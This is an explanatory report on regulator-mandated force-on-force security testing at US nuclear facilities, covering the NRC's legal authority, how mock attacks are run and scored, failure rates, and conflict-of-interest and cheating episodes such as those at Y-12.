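# Regulator-mandated adversarial security testing of critical facilities and its legal authority

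## What is mandated adversarial testing, and where can the power to require it come from?

In mandated adversarial security testing, a public authority that can penalise a company requires it to undergo a mock attack on its premises or computer systems. The fullest record comes from American nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear facilities, puts each plant through such an attack every three years. In the attack described by the NRC (2013), fit, well-trained people in camouflage approach the perimeter at night. They carry realistic weapons that fire blanks and laser beams, and the lasers record hits and misses. Only the attackers and the NRC's inspection team, which includes serving members of the US Special Operations Command, know which target inside the plant they are trying to reach. The plant knows the date because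 it has to field two guard forces at once, one for the exercise and one to keep guarding the reactor. In 2013 the attacks took place over three days and nights, with different methods and targets. By 2025 the NRC was running two exercises per inspection.

In an adversarial test, people imitate an attacker and try to defeat the defences of an operator, meaning the company or body that runs a facility, network or system. Those defences can be physical or digital. European Union law, for example, requires some banks to undergo covert attacks on their live computer systems.

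The NRC also requires more familiar checks that don't involve an opponent. Section 73.55 of the federal nuclear regulations, *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), requires a plant to audit its security programme at least every 24 months, using reviewers independent of the people who manage it. Under the same section, staff must test intrusion alarms at least once every seven days, equipment used for searches every day, and on-site communications at the start of every shift. The weekly test can confirm that an alarm works, but it doesn't test whether a guard would reach the right door in time after the alarm rings.

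Drills are harder to separate from adversarial testing. Since 2011 the NRC has required plants to rehearse an emergency that begins with a hostile act. Utility Dive, a trade publication, described one such drill with a simulated attack, hundreds of participants and a mock news conference. The NRC wanted staff to practise sheltering responders from gunfire, treating large numbers of casualties and running a plant that is partly on fire, so the drill starts from an attack but does not aim to beat the guards. The "tactical response drill" is closer to adversarial testing. Under Appendix B to the NRC's security regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, everyone with a part in the armed response must take part in one of these drills each quarter and in one force-on-force exercise each year, which is a mock armed attack fought with simulated weapons against the site's own security force. Both must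 challenge the site's defences, but the plant chooses the scope of a training drill and may confine it to one part of the defence, such as a single gate, so the drill may not show whether the whole defence would hold.

### Why a compliant plant can still lose

A licensee is a company or other organization with official permission to build or run a nuclear facility, or to possess nuclear material. Before a licensee may operate a reactor, the NRC must approve its security plan, which lists the guards, barriers and procedures the licensee must maintain at that site. Current regulations divide this into four plans, covering physical security, guard training, response to an attack, and computer security. The licensee must make firm commitments in the plan, such as how many armed responders it will keep available at the site at all times, and that number may not fall below ten.

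The plan is based on the design basis threat, the regulator's official description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains that the description covers the number of attackers, their training, and the weapons and tactics they could use. The details are secret. The NRC first issued the description in 1977 and has revised it as threats have changed. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at the Three Mile Island plant, it added a vehicle bomb, and plants had to install vehicle barriers. The design basis threat also limits a licensee's duty, so a site does not break the rule merely because a larger force than the one described would defeat it. In 2003 the commission set it at the largest threat it thought a private guard force could reasonably be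 required to defend against under existing law.

A licensee must therefore do what its plan lists and be able to stop the attackers in the official description. An inspector with a checklist can verify the plan's commitments, but that ability is much harder to judge from documents. Shirley Jackson, then the NRC's chairman, drew this distinction at the agency's *Briefing on Safeguards Performance Assessment* (1999), saying that ordinary inspections evaluated compliance with plan commitments and assessed security programmes, while the mock attacks were a supplementary evaluation of how licensees responded.

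Many nuclear plants failed when tested, although each needed an approved security plan to operate. According to Edwin Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998, and at 27 of them the guards failed to stop the mock attackers from reaching their objective. Lyman directs nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has campaigned for stricter plant security for decades, but the GAO's findings suggest that the tests favored the guards. The GAO reviewed reports on 80 exercises held up to September 2001 and found that plants had defended themselves with more personnel than on a normal day, against attackers without training in terrorist tactics. The guards would probably have done worse on an ordinary night against a competent enemy.

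Results have improved a great deal since. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 lists 33 completed exercises, of which 30 were effective, one marginal and two ineffective. The older figure counts plants and this one counts exercises, so the rates are not strictly comparable. "Ineffective" means, roughly, that the attackers disabled a complete target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to nuclear fuel. Yet NRC staff told the commissioners in 2026 that the exercises still expose weaknesses that security plans and other documents do not readily show. One of their examples is friendly fire. After watching the mock battles, inspectors advised licensees on how guards should move and identify targets to avoid shooting one another.

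The preference for performance over paperwork can also support less inspection. In April 2026 the NRC approved a security inspection programme that uses about half the resources of the old one. The agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* defends the change by arguing that inspectors should assess a plant's overall security activities instead of a list of discrete requirements.

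### Four questions

People who argue about compulsory testing are often arguing about different things. Four questions need separate answers:

1. Must the operator test at all? That is, does any law oblige it to hold or undergo an adversarial test, and how often?
2. Must it admit outside testers, meaning testers whom it neither employs nor controls?
3. Who designs the attack? Whoever chooses the target, the method and the strength of the attacking team largely decides how hard the test is.
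4. What follows from failure? The answer can be anything from a private list of repairs to a fine or the loss of a licence.

American nuclear plants undergo two kinds of force-on-force exercise, and the answers differ between them. This is how matters stood in 2025:

| | Exercise run by the NRC | Licensee's own annual exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Must the operator test? | Yes, every three years | Yes, every year |
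| Must it admit outside testers? | Yes. NRC inspectors direct the exercise, and a trained team under industry management plays the attackers | No. The rule sets the attackers' abilities and leaves their employer open, though NRC inspectors observe some exercises |
| Who designs the attack? | NRC inspectors, though the licensee may object to a scenario as unrealistic | The licensee |
| What follows from failure? | The NRC grades the deficiency and verifies that the licensee deals with it | The licensee enters the problem in its own corrective-action programme |

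In both columns, American nuclear plants have to undergo mock attacks, but the industry and its critics have fought mostly over who controls the attacks. In the late 1990s the plant owners were willing to hold exercises, but by Lyman's account they proposed to conduct the exercises themselves while the NRC watched. David Orrik, who led the NRC's testing team, called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". The same issue decided the vote of April 2026. Plants will still have to hold exercises, but *Staff Requirements*, a memorandum by the commission's secretary, Carrie Safford (2026), records that licensees will get a larger part in writing the scenarios, and that after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC should move to observing a single exercise that the licensee conducts.

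Failing a test usually has mild consequences. The NRC grades security findings at power plants by colour, from green (very low significance) to red (high), and can order a plant to shut down. According to its report for 2025, every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 received a green finding, which requires no further action once the licensee has corrected the problem. The correction may be expensive. An operator that refuses a compulsory test, however, breaks the law that requires the test, even if its defences are good.

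### Six sources of authority

A regulator needs authority to compel a test. The possible sources of that authority appear below, roughly from strongest to weakest. A source is strong if an operator has little room to dispute the demand and later officials cannot easily drop it.

1. A statute that names the test. Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 2005 and which appears in the U.S. Code (2014), directs the NRC to conduct security evaluations at least once every three years at the classes of facility it considers appropriate, and requires those evaluations to include force-on-force exercises.
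2. A regulation under a general statute. Here the legislature gives the agency broad power over security and the agency writes the testing duty itself, as the NRC did with the annual exercises in Appendix B.
3. A licence condition or an order. After the attacks of September 2001 the NRC imposed new duties on its licensees through a series of orders, on guard training and defensive strategy among other things, and meant from the start to turn them into general regulations later.
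4. A contract. The operator accepts scrutiny as a term of business, and its pay may depend on the result. A federal law that Counsel Stack's *Assessments of emergency preparedness of defense nuclear facilities* reproduces makes the Energy Department weigh emergency preparedness, including the seniority of the staff who join exercises, when it evaluates the fees of contractors who run its defence nuclear sites. Those are emergency exercises and not mock attacks, but the lever would work the same way.
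5. A general power to inspect. Section 73.55 comes close to one: when an authorised NRC representative asks, a licensee must demonstrate that it can meet the commission's requirements, including the ability of its armed personnel to carry out their duties.
6. Voluntary agreement under pressure. In October 2001 the NRC advised licensees to consider hiring more guards and to be cautious about temporary employees, and then sent inspectors to see whether they had followed the advice. In February 2002, the GAO found, it ordered many of the same steps.

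The ranking is rough. An order ranks below a regulation because it applies only to the licensees it names, but it binds them just as firmly and can be issued much faster. A regulation lasts only as long as the agency wants to keep it. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), for example, proposed in June of that year to overhaul the agency's physical security rules, including those on training.

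Contracts rank above inspection powers for a different reason, which is that the parties can specify a mock attack in as much detail as they like. A power to inspect usually lets officials enter, look, copy records and ask questions, and it is far from obvious that it also lets them stage an attack. The demonstration clause in section 73.55 goes further than most, since a licensee could hardly demonstrate its guards' abilities without having them do something. But the clause puts that duty on the licensee and contains nothing about admitting a hostile team or letting the NRC choose the target. A power can therefore be enough to make an operator test without settling who designs the attack.

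An agency can run a testing programme for years without a statute that names it, but it can also end the programme quickly. The NRC ran mock attacks for about fourteen years before any statute named them. In 1998 NRC managers cancelled the programme, and it came back only after staff members dissented and Jackson ordered it reinstated. Neither decision required Congress to act. Since 2005 anyone who wants to end the NRC's own exercises has had to contend with section 170D, which is why Lyman calls the industry's request to replace those exercises "legally dubious".

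Private companies seldom face this kind of test. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, last updated in 2020, the NRC wrote that it knew of no other federal regulator that conducts force-on-force exercises at private sites. The Energy and Defense departments also use the method, but they test their own facilities, so they don't need to compel an outside owner.

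## How does a mock attack on a nuclear plant work, and who plays the attacker?

An NRC force-on-force inspection usually starts several weeks before the inspectors arrive. Risk analysts from the agency's headquarters read the plant's operating procedures, consult its engineers and security staff, and list the target sets from which the inspectors will later choose. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2009), the analysts used to visit the plant only during the inspectors' first week there, which left little time to settle disagreements before the exercises.

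A target set can include human actions as well as machinery. If the attackers destroy a pump but an operator could still cool the fuel by opening a valve by hand, the attackers have to stop the operator too. Plants have an incentive to claim many such rescue actions, because each one gives the attackers more to do. Under a procedure that took effect in 2009, a plant gets credit for an action only if its operators have the training and equipment for it and could physically carry it out during an attack, without confronting the attackers or crossing ground that the attackers hold.

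The NRC notifies the plant eight to twelve weeks before the mock attack. The plant needs that time to schedule two guard forces and to train the controllers, usually plant employees, who act as umpires during the exercise.

### From planning week to exercise week

As of 2025, inspectors spent two separate weeks at the plant. In the first, which the NRC calls planning week, they toured the site, read its written defence strategy and ran tabletop drills, in which they and plant staff talked through a series of attacks using a mock-up of the facility. These drills show how many defenders the plant has, where they stand, and what the police and federal agencies would do. In 2009, the inspector general's auditors found that inspectors also tested the intrusion sensors for gaps an attacker could use and watched a sample of guards demonstrate their tactics.

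The inspectors then write attack scenarios that target whatever looks weakest, with help from the special-operations advisers on their team. According to the NRC, these advisers also give the attackers technical advice, help the inspectors judge the guards, and make their own assessment of how well the attackers performed. That assessment matters because a plant can win just because the attackers were slow or half-hearted.

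The mock attackers may not exceed the design basis threat. The public outline in the NRC's regulations describes well-trained people, willing to kill or die, who may attack in several groups through several entry points. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, a vehicle bomb and an accomplice inside the plant.

At the end of planning week, the inspectors give the scenarios to the mock adversary force, the trained team that plays the attackers. The team develops each scenario into a detailed plan, which the inspectors approve and give to the licensee. The licensee needs the plan because plant employees must decide where the controllers will stand and how to simulate actions that would be unsafe to perform. Those employees sign a "trusted agent" agreement not to share the details, since the guards who will fight in the exercise are not supposed to learn anything about the plan.

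The attackers rehearse during the two weeks between planning week and exercise week. In that time, the licensee may challenge any part of a scenario that it considers unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat. If it can't agree with the lead inspector, it can take the dispute up through NRC management. The NRC will lengthen the interval to three weeks in 2027, after outside parties asked for more time or otherwise commented on the schedule. A persuasive licensee could presumably soften an attack at this stage, and NRC staff have disagreed about how hard the attacks should be. Most of the regional inspectors whom the auditors interviewed in 2009 thought the inspections were too adversarial, and a few thought the scenarios exaggerated the real threat. Headquarters staff who gave an opinion thought the tests were fair.

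The NRC runs two mock attacks during exercise week, down from three until 2014. Players on both sides wear sensors that sound an alarm when a laser beam hits them. The NRC brings this equipment, under an agreement with the Department of Energy, because the plants' own sets vary in safety and capability.

Inspectors also watch for signs that the guards have advance knowledge of the attack. Because inspectors know where each guard starts and how long the run to the next position should take, a guard who arrives early gives them reason to suspect a leak. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) reports that NRC staff described this method but admitted that nobody can see everything that happens in an exercise.

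After the mock attack, the licensee holds its own critique of what went wrong, and the inspectors evaluate both the exercise and the critique. They check that the licensee has entered every deficiency in its corrective-action programme. If they find a serious weakness, the plant has to fix it or put a temporary measure in place, such as an extra guard post, while it works on a permanent fix.

Some of the artificiality in mock attacks is unavoidable, but some comes from carelessness. The GAO's *Efforts Made to Upgrade Security* (2006) drew on three inspections that its staff watched after the NRC had redesigned the programme. During a safety walk before one exercise, a plant employee made gestures that may have shown the guards the attackers' targets for that evening. At another inspection, guards could see attackers getting into position inside the fence before the exercise started. One plant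 used volunteers with no security background as controllers. The attacks also tended to begin soon after the agreed window opened, on the same schedule of day and night each time, so a guard who had talked to colleagues at other plants could guess roughly when an attack would start.

The GAO also noted that an exercise ends when the guards stop the attack, so it may never test the inner defences of a plant with strong outer ones. Danielle Brian, who led the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), made a broader complaint in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*. She argued that real terrorists would have speed, surprise and violence on their side, and that the exercises tested none of them. That seems too strong about speed, since the guards do have to reach their positions in time, but it is hard to dispute about surprise, because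 they know which week the attack will come.

### What counts as losing

The NRC sorts completed exercises into four categories:

- **Effective.** The licensee carried out its defence strategy effectively, in line with its approved security plan and the NRC's other requirements.
- **Marginal.** The guards saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers "destroyed" part of it before the guards stopped them.
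- **Indeterminate.** Something distorted the exercise so badly that nobody can tell who would have won.
- **Ineffective.** The licensee did not show that it could carry out its defence strategy effectively. In practice, the attackers disabled or destroyed every element of the target set that the inspectors had chosen.

An exercise can be ruled indeterminate because equipment broke or umpires were confused, but also because the guards won by improvising in a way that contradicted their training or that the plant's strategy did not foresee. The NRC wants to know whether the strategy works, and a lucky improvisation doesn't show that. The marginal category is less settled. When NRC staff described the programme to the commissioners in 2026, they listed only the other three categories. Under their definitions, a marginal result would probably have counted as effective, because the complete target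 set survived.

A bad performance can lead to more than the mild green grade that every ineffective exercise received from 2018 to 2025. In one inspection that the GAO watched, some or all of the attackers got inside the plant's protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two. Because of trouble with the laser equipment and poorly trained controllers, nobody could be sure whether the guards had "killed" the attackers first. The NRC decided it could not validate the plant's strategy, kept inspectors at the site until the licensee had installed more security equipment, and ordered a second inspection.

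The licensee told the GAO that it spent $37 million in the six months before the NRC returned for a second exercise. It raised guard posts that had stood at ground level, demolished buildings that attackers could hide behind, added cameras and moved more guards inside. The plant won the second exercise. The prospect of another inspection seems to have motivated this licensee more than a colour-coded rating would have, even though the plant had not clearly lost the first exercise.

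### How often do the guards lose?

In 2025 the NRC planned 36 exercises in 18 inspections. Bad weather stopped two of them and a lapse in federal funding stopped one, which left 33, and the guards lost two of those. These figures support more than one failure rate:

| What is counted | Failures | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 2 | 33 | 6.1% |
| Inspections, if one plant lost both exercises | 1 | 18 | 5.6% |
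| Inspections, if two plants lost one exercise each | 2 | 18 | 11.1% |

The NRC keeps the details of its findings in a non-public annex, so outsiders don't know which of the last two rows is right. The loss rates per exercise and per inspection can differ because each inspection includes two exercises. If a plant has a 6 percent chance of losing each exercise, and the results are independent, its chance of losing at least one of two is 1 − 0.94², or about 12 percent. The results probably aren't independent, though, because a plant with a bad strategy would tend to lose both exercises. That would bring the rate per inspection closer to the rate per exercise.

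One of the 18 inspections took place at a factory that handles highly enriched uranium, and the other 17 at power plants. Both failures must have happened at power plants, since both received green findings and the NRC does not colour-code findings at fuel factories. The rate for power plants alone is therefore slightly higher, at 5.9 or 11.8 percent of inspections. None of these rates deserves much weight by itself, because the numbers are so small that one more lost exercise would have raised the rate per exercise from 6 to 9 percent.

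The NRC counted eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year and none in two of the years. That is an average of one a year out of about 18 inspections, or roughly 6 percent. Lyman estimates that five to ten percent of plants still fail each year, so this rate is near the bottom of that range.

The figures from the 1990s look far worse. Lyman's 27 failures at 57 plants give a failure rate of 47 percent. The count of 57 is reliable because 68 plants were operating, and the NRC (1998) announced that November that 11 sites were still waiting for an evaluation. But the difference between 47 percent and 6 percent does not show that plants have become eight times better at defending themselves.

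The older figure counts plants, and a plant failed if it lost any one of the mock attacks during an evaluation. If, for illustration, each evaluation had three attacks with independent results, a plant with a 19 percent chance of losing each attack would have a 47 percent chance of losing at least one. On that assumption, the loss rate per attack would have fallen from about 19 percent to 6 percent, which is still a large drop.

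Most of the other differences made the old tests easier. The plants had up to a year's notice, and many used it to add guards. An NRC official told the GAO that in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, the plant used more guards than its security plan called for, by an average of 80 percent. The plants could send the extra guards home afterwards, because the NRC could hold a plant only to its plan.

The GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) suggests that extra preparation may have helped plants defend against mock attacks. It covers all 80 evaluations held from 1991 to 2001. In 45 of them, the plant had strengthened its defences for the occasion with extra guards, training, barriers or firing positions, and it lost at least one exercise in 10 of those evaluations (22 percent). In the other 35, the plant relied on the defences in its security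 plan, and it lost at least one exercise in 19 (54 percent).

The plants in that comparison chose whether to prepare, so it wasn't an experiment, and the better-run ones may have prepared more. The sorting was also unreliable. The evaluation reports recorded extra guards in only 11 cases, far fewer than the NRC official remembered, so some of the 35 plants classed as unprepared had probably brought them in too. If so, plants with only their ordinary defences may have lost more than 54 percent of the time.

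The attackers were weaker, too. POGO told the Senate in 2002 that plants had to defend against only three outside attackers. The NRC didn't even use everything the design basis threat allowed, because, the official in charge of the programme told the GAO, full-strength attacks would have beaten so many plants that the programme might not have survived. In 2003 the NRC enlarged the design basis threat to include more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a bigger vehicle bomb, and the exercises the GAO watched afterwards used the full number of attackers.

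Scoring is the last difference, and it is unclear which side it favors. Players in the 1990s mostly carried rubber guns, and plant employees decided who had hit whom. In one exercise these judges could not tell when anyone had "fired". Even the number of failures is uncertain. Orrik, who led the tests, told a House committee in 2002 that the attackers had simulated sabotaging a target set in 46 percent of tests. The GAO's figures add up to 29 losses in 80 evaluations, or 36 percent. If Lyman's 27 failures at the first 57 plants were among those 29 losses, only two of the remaining 23 evaluations could have been losses. Such a sudden improvement is hard to believe, so the three counts probably used different definitions of failure.

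Still, a plant that wins today has less notice and beats a larger, better-trained and better-armed force than the one that beat so many plants in the 1990s. The improvement must be real, and the money plants spent makes it plausible. In 1998 the NRC's internal *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View* found that the weaknesses exposed by the exercises were in the number of guards and how they responded, and owners can improve both by spending more. By June 2004, according to the industry's own survey, they had spent over $1.2 billion on security since September 2001. Plants may also do better partly because they have now been through seven cycles of these inspections and have presumably learned how the NRC tends to attack.

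### Who plays the attacker?

Until 2001 the industry supplied the attackers. Lyman has written that the NRC did, but the GAO and the NRC's inspector general both found otherwise. The attackers were off-duty guards from the plant, guards from other plants, police officers and sometimes plant managers, who had little or no training even in defence. The GAO pointed out that some of these people had an interest in losing, because their defeat would make the plant's security look adequate.

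In 2003, when the NRC tested a tougher style of exercise, its staff concluded that these teams didn't always attack like a competent enemy. That December the staff gave the commissioners five options: carry on as before, let each plant train its own team to an NRC standard, have the industry train a single pool of attackers, build a team of NRC employees or contractors, or use people from elsewhere in the federal government. The staff recommended the industry pool. They didn't think they could recruit the 40 people with special-operations or security training needed for an in-house team by the commission's October 2004 deadline. They also liked that guards would spend two or three years as attackers, then return to their plants and teach their colleagues how attackers think.

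The plant owners had opposed a single team. They worried that people who staged mock attacks for a living would become skilled enough to exceed the design basis threat. The concern had some basis, because the threat description covers the attackers' training as well as their number, and a plant has no duty to defeat better attackers than the ones described. But the same argument would justify keeping the attackers mediocre. The commission voted for the industry pool anyway and told its staff to be ready to build an NRC team if the pool proved inadequate.

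In June 2003 the Department of Energy offered in writing to supply the NRC with both attackers and controllers, but the NRC staff left this offer out of their written options. The NRC section chief who drew up the options told the inspector general that, when he briefed the commissioners, he had named the department as a possible contractor but had not mentioned its written offer. The chairman and two commissioners did not recall hearing of one. The inspector general concluded that the offer was workable and should have been among the options.

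In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the plant owners, gave a three-year contract for the attacking team to Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. Members of Congress protested, and POGO (2004) wrote to the NRC to object that Wackenhut would be both providing security and testing it. An NRC division director recalled wondering at the time whether Wackenhut's attackers would go easier on Wackenhut's guards than on its competitors'.

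NEI responded in September 2004 with three commitments:

- The manager of the attacking team would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive and no longer to the head of its nuclear guard business.
- The team would recruit from all nuclear sites, including those that other companies guarded.
- Nobody would take part in an attack on their home plant.

Staff could check the last two against the team's roster. By 2006, about a third of the attackers came from other security companies. The reporting line was harder to verify. An NRC official looked at Wackenhut's organisation chart and met its chief executive, but NEI's director of security admitted that NEI had to take the chief executive's word for it.

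Defenders of the arrangement had some good arguments. Wackenhut's officials pointed out that any security company with the right experience would have faced similar suspicion. One NRC commissioner thought the old system was worse, since plants had used their own guards as attackers. The NRC also still wrote the scenarios, watched the exercises and decided the results. That control limits what a biased attacking team can do, but it doesn't ensure that the attackers try their hardest, and it would be hard to tell if one ran a little slower than they could.

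In 2006, the NRC Office of the Inspector General accepted that NEI and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps. Its investigators watched exercises at three plants and found no sign that guards had learned of the plans in advance. But they concluded that nobody could guarantee a complete separation between Wackenhut's attackers and its guards. The NRC could not enforce the three commitments because they were voluntary.

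The investigators did find that information about the exercises had reached people who didn't need it. The NRC had given two of its contractors a schedule for the next three years, which they had no operational need for. A plant employee on loan to NEI may have passed on the date of an exercise at one of their employer's plants, after an official there tried to get the date as early as possible. And in March 2006 the manager of the attacking team, whose job was to keep it separate from the guard business, moved to an operations post elsewhere in Wackenhut. These findings suggest that in an industry this small, keeping attackers and defenders separate depends a good deal on people staying in the same job, though they don't show that anyone deliberately lost an exercise.

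By 2026 the industry managed two attacking teams, one run by NEI and the other by Entergy and NextEra, which both own nuclear plants. Since 2019 any licensee has been able to set up its own team with NRC approval. Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest in these exercises, which it does through three safeguards: an attacking team independent of the guards, standardised laser equipment, and scenarios that inspectors write with little input from the licensee. None of these safeguards applies when a licensee runs its own annual exercise and the NRC only observes, the model the commission chose in 2026 for the years after 2028.

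### The Energy Department and Y-12

In the GAO's 2003 comparison, the Department of Energy's mock attacks looked better than the NRC's. The department drew its attackers from the guards at all its nuclear sites and trained them in offensive tactics. It tested the full design basis threat and often went beyond it. Unlike the NRC at the time, it required sites to make permanent any improvements to their defences for an exercise, and inspectors came back to check.

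That same summer, however, a test went wrong at the department's Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes nuclear weapon components and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 the guards there defeated all four mock attacks, although computer simulations had predicted that they would lose two decisively. The site's manager became suspicious and called in investigators. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two guards who were due to take part had been allowed to watch the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Anyone who had seen them could tell from certain early events which attack was under way. The two guards denied that this had affected their actions, but the investigators called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

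The investigators then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s, under successive contractors. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, and whether to expect a diversion. Guards had parked trucks where they would provide cover. Supervisors had swapped in their best people, or kept spare guards armed and waiting. Some guards had disabled their laser sensors by putting the batteries in backwards or covering the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline, so hits on them did not register.

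These older stories rest on testimony alone, since the investigators found no documents to confirm or refute them. Two employees whom witnesses had named denied passing on any secret information, though one conceded that guards had tampered with the sensors years earlier. The evidence about June 2003 is much firmer. It also shows why an outside prediction is useful, because four wins out of four would have looked like a good result without the simulations.

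Wackenhut Services, a subsidiary of Wackenhut, guarded Y-12 and helped to plan the tests that its own guards would face. The investigators asked the department to consider whether one contractor should do both. A department official told the NRC's inspector general that if the NRC had accepted the department's offer, the attackers would probably have come from Wackenhut Services. The subsidiary guarded no commercial nuclear plants, so using it would have avoided the conflict of interest that caused the uproar in 2004. But its guards had seen a test in advance in the same month that the department made the offer.

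A second leak at Y-12 came from the government. In July 2012 intruders breached the site's security, and the Department of Energy (DOE) sent a team to examine its guards. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) examined how the test materials got out. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, a news report on the findings, the government had emailed a test to the company that ran the site without telling it to keep the test secret. The company forwarded the email to a manager at the guard contractor, and the test reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a training aid although its heading identified it as a test key. The contractor's employees maintained that they had not meant to cheat. The inspector general found this claim questionable but could not disprove it.

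Unlike the NRC, the department has power over these tests because it owns the sites and hires the guards. At Oak Ridge, its contract required Wackenhut to achieve a set level of protection and follow the department's regulations to earn its full fee. The inspector general could therefore recommend that officials consider the leaked test when setting the fee. But tying the fee to performance also gives a contractor a reason to want its guards to win. The NRC had no such power over Wackenhut in 2004 because the company's contract was with NEI. NEI could cancel the contract with ten days' notice, while the NRC could only threaten to create its own attacking team.

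## Could US nuclear plants be made to take part before 2005?

No regulation required nuclear power plants to take part in the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation (OSRE), the programme through which the NRC tested their security from 1991 to 2001. Section 73.55(a) of the agency's rules required every plant to have a security system designed to protect against the design basis threat, but not to prove in a mock battle that the system worked. William Travers, then the agency's most senior staff official, warned the commissioners in *Rulemaking Plan, Physical Security Requirements for Exercising Power Reactor Licensees' Capability* (1999) that without such a requirement, the NRC would be less sure that plants could stop an armed assault.

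In practice the NRC enforced each plant's security plan. Paragraphs (b) to (h) of section 73.55 contained the specific requirements, each licensee set out in its plan how it would meet them, and the approved plan became a condition of its licence. From the early 1980s, on advice from the agency's lawyers, NRC staff treated any plant that followed its plan as compliant, so they did not cite a plant for a violation when its guards lost a mock attack. In a letter from the NRC (1999) to Representative Edward Markey, Shirley Jackson gave this as the reason none of the 27 plants where the evaluations had found weaknesses received a notice of violation. She wrote that all of them had corrected the weaknesses anyway.

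Inspectors also had little freedom to demand tests themselves. According to a 1998 NRC review panel, the head of the agency's reactor office told them in July 1992 to request only those equipment tests that a plant's security plan specified or that the licensee normally performed. The instruction mainly concerned equipment such as alarms, but an inspector who couldn't request an unusual alarm test could hardly have demanded a mock attack.

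The NRC had already closed this gap for factories that hold enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium to be useful for weapons, which are covered by section 73.46 of its rules. A 1986 comparison found that the Department of Energy had increased its emphasis on guards' weapons, training and exercises at its own sites, and in 1988 the NRC added an exercise requirement for the factories. Telfair, Moul and colleagues (1989) described the requirement in *Tactical Exercise Planning Handbook*. In the first year, every shift of guards had to hold an exercise at least once every three months, and at least half of these had to be force-on-force. From the second year, every shift needed an exercise every four months, a third of them force-on-force. NRC representatives would watch one force-on-force exercise a year at each factory.

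The rule was fairly lenient, since the factories wrote their own scenarios and the handbook described the exercises as practice, with no pass or fail. But a factory that skipped its exercises would have broken a regulation, unlike a reactor owner that did the same. Section 73.20 also required the factories to maintain the ability to protect against the design basis threat. The difference probably arose partly because separate NRC offices oversaw the factories and the reactors.

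### Did a plant that lost break the law?

One side in the dispute thought that a plant that lost to the design basis threat was already violating section 73.55(a). Eldon Greenberg, a lawyer for the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group concerned with nuclear terrorism, made this case at the NRC's briefing of May 1999. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Section 73.55(a) requires a plant to protect against the design basis threat.
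2. The specific requirements in paragraphs (b) to (h) are only a minimum. Under the rule, a security system had to include them but was "not necessarily" limited to them.
3. If mock attackers who stay within the design basis threat reach and "destroy" a complete target set, the plant has shown that it cannot protect against that threat.
4. The plant is therefore in violation even if it has followed its security plan, and an order to improve would only hold it to a duty it already had.

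The third step is the weakest. David Orrik's team counted a loss whenever the attackers reached and simulated sabotaging a target set, and it had instructions not to consider what the reactor's operators might do to save the fuel. Richard Rosano, who headed the NRC's reactor safeguards section, reviewed the reports and found significant vulnerabilities in only 6 or 7 percent of cases, compared with Orrik's 47 percent. NEI, the plant owners' association, also objected, arguing that radiological sabotage should mean an act that endangers the public, and that a reactor's containment building might keep the radiation in even if the core was damaged.

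Other features of the tests made a loss stronger evidence against the plant. The attackers were weaker than the design basis threat allowed, and Paul Leventhal, president of the Nuclear Control Institute, complained that their accomplice inside the plant only supplied information, although the official threat included an insider who joined in the attack. A plant that lost to this weaker force would presumably have lost to the full one too. A loss was therefore good evidence that a plant fell short of section 73.55(a), but further analysis was needed to show that the public would have been in danger.

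The opposing argument started from the approved plan. Rosano described the staff's long-standing interpretation at the briefing, and Travers supplied the part about backfits later that year:

1. A licensee writes its security plan to satisfy paragraphs (b) to (h), and the NRC approves it.
2. Section 73.55(a) lets the commission accept other security measures if they give the same high assurance of protection against sabotage. By approving a plan, the NRC has in effect told the licensee that following it is enough to protect against the design basis threat.
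3. A licensee that follows its approved plan is therefore in compliance, even if its guards lose a mock attack.
4. If the NRC then demands more than the plan contains, it has changed its position. Under section 50.109 of the regulations, a backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, procedures or organisation that results from a new or amended rule, or from a staff interpretation that differs from the previous one.
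5. The upgrade is therefore a backfit, and the NRC has to justify it before imposing it.

The second step is the doubtful one here. Karen Cyr, the NRC's general counsel, conceded that the agency had not always gone back to confirm that an approved plan met the overall objective. She also told the commissioners that the NRC could make plants meet that objective, and could have done so all along. So she didn't think that approving a plan prevented the agency from requiring more. The staff had chosen to enforce only the plan.

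The NRC had contradicted itself on whether it could make plants correct the weaknesses its inspections found. In a February 1991 paper, its staff told the commissioners that most of the significant weaknesses found by an earlier inspection programme involved capabilities that section 73.55 specifically required. In a December 1992 paper, the staff described similar findings as weaknesses for licensees to correct, recognising that they went beyond what the agency could enforce. By 1996 all four NRC regional offices were asking for new rules, including one to require periodic response drills. The 1998 review panel found that nobody had resolved the conflict between the two papers.

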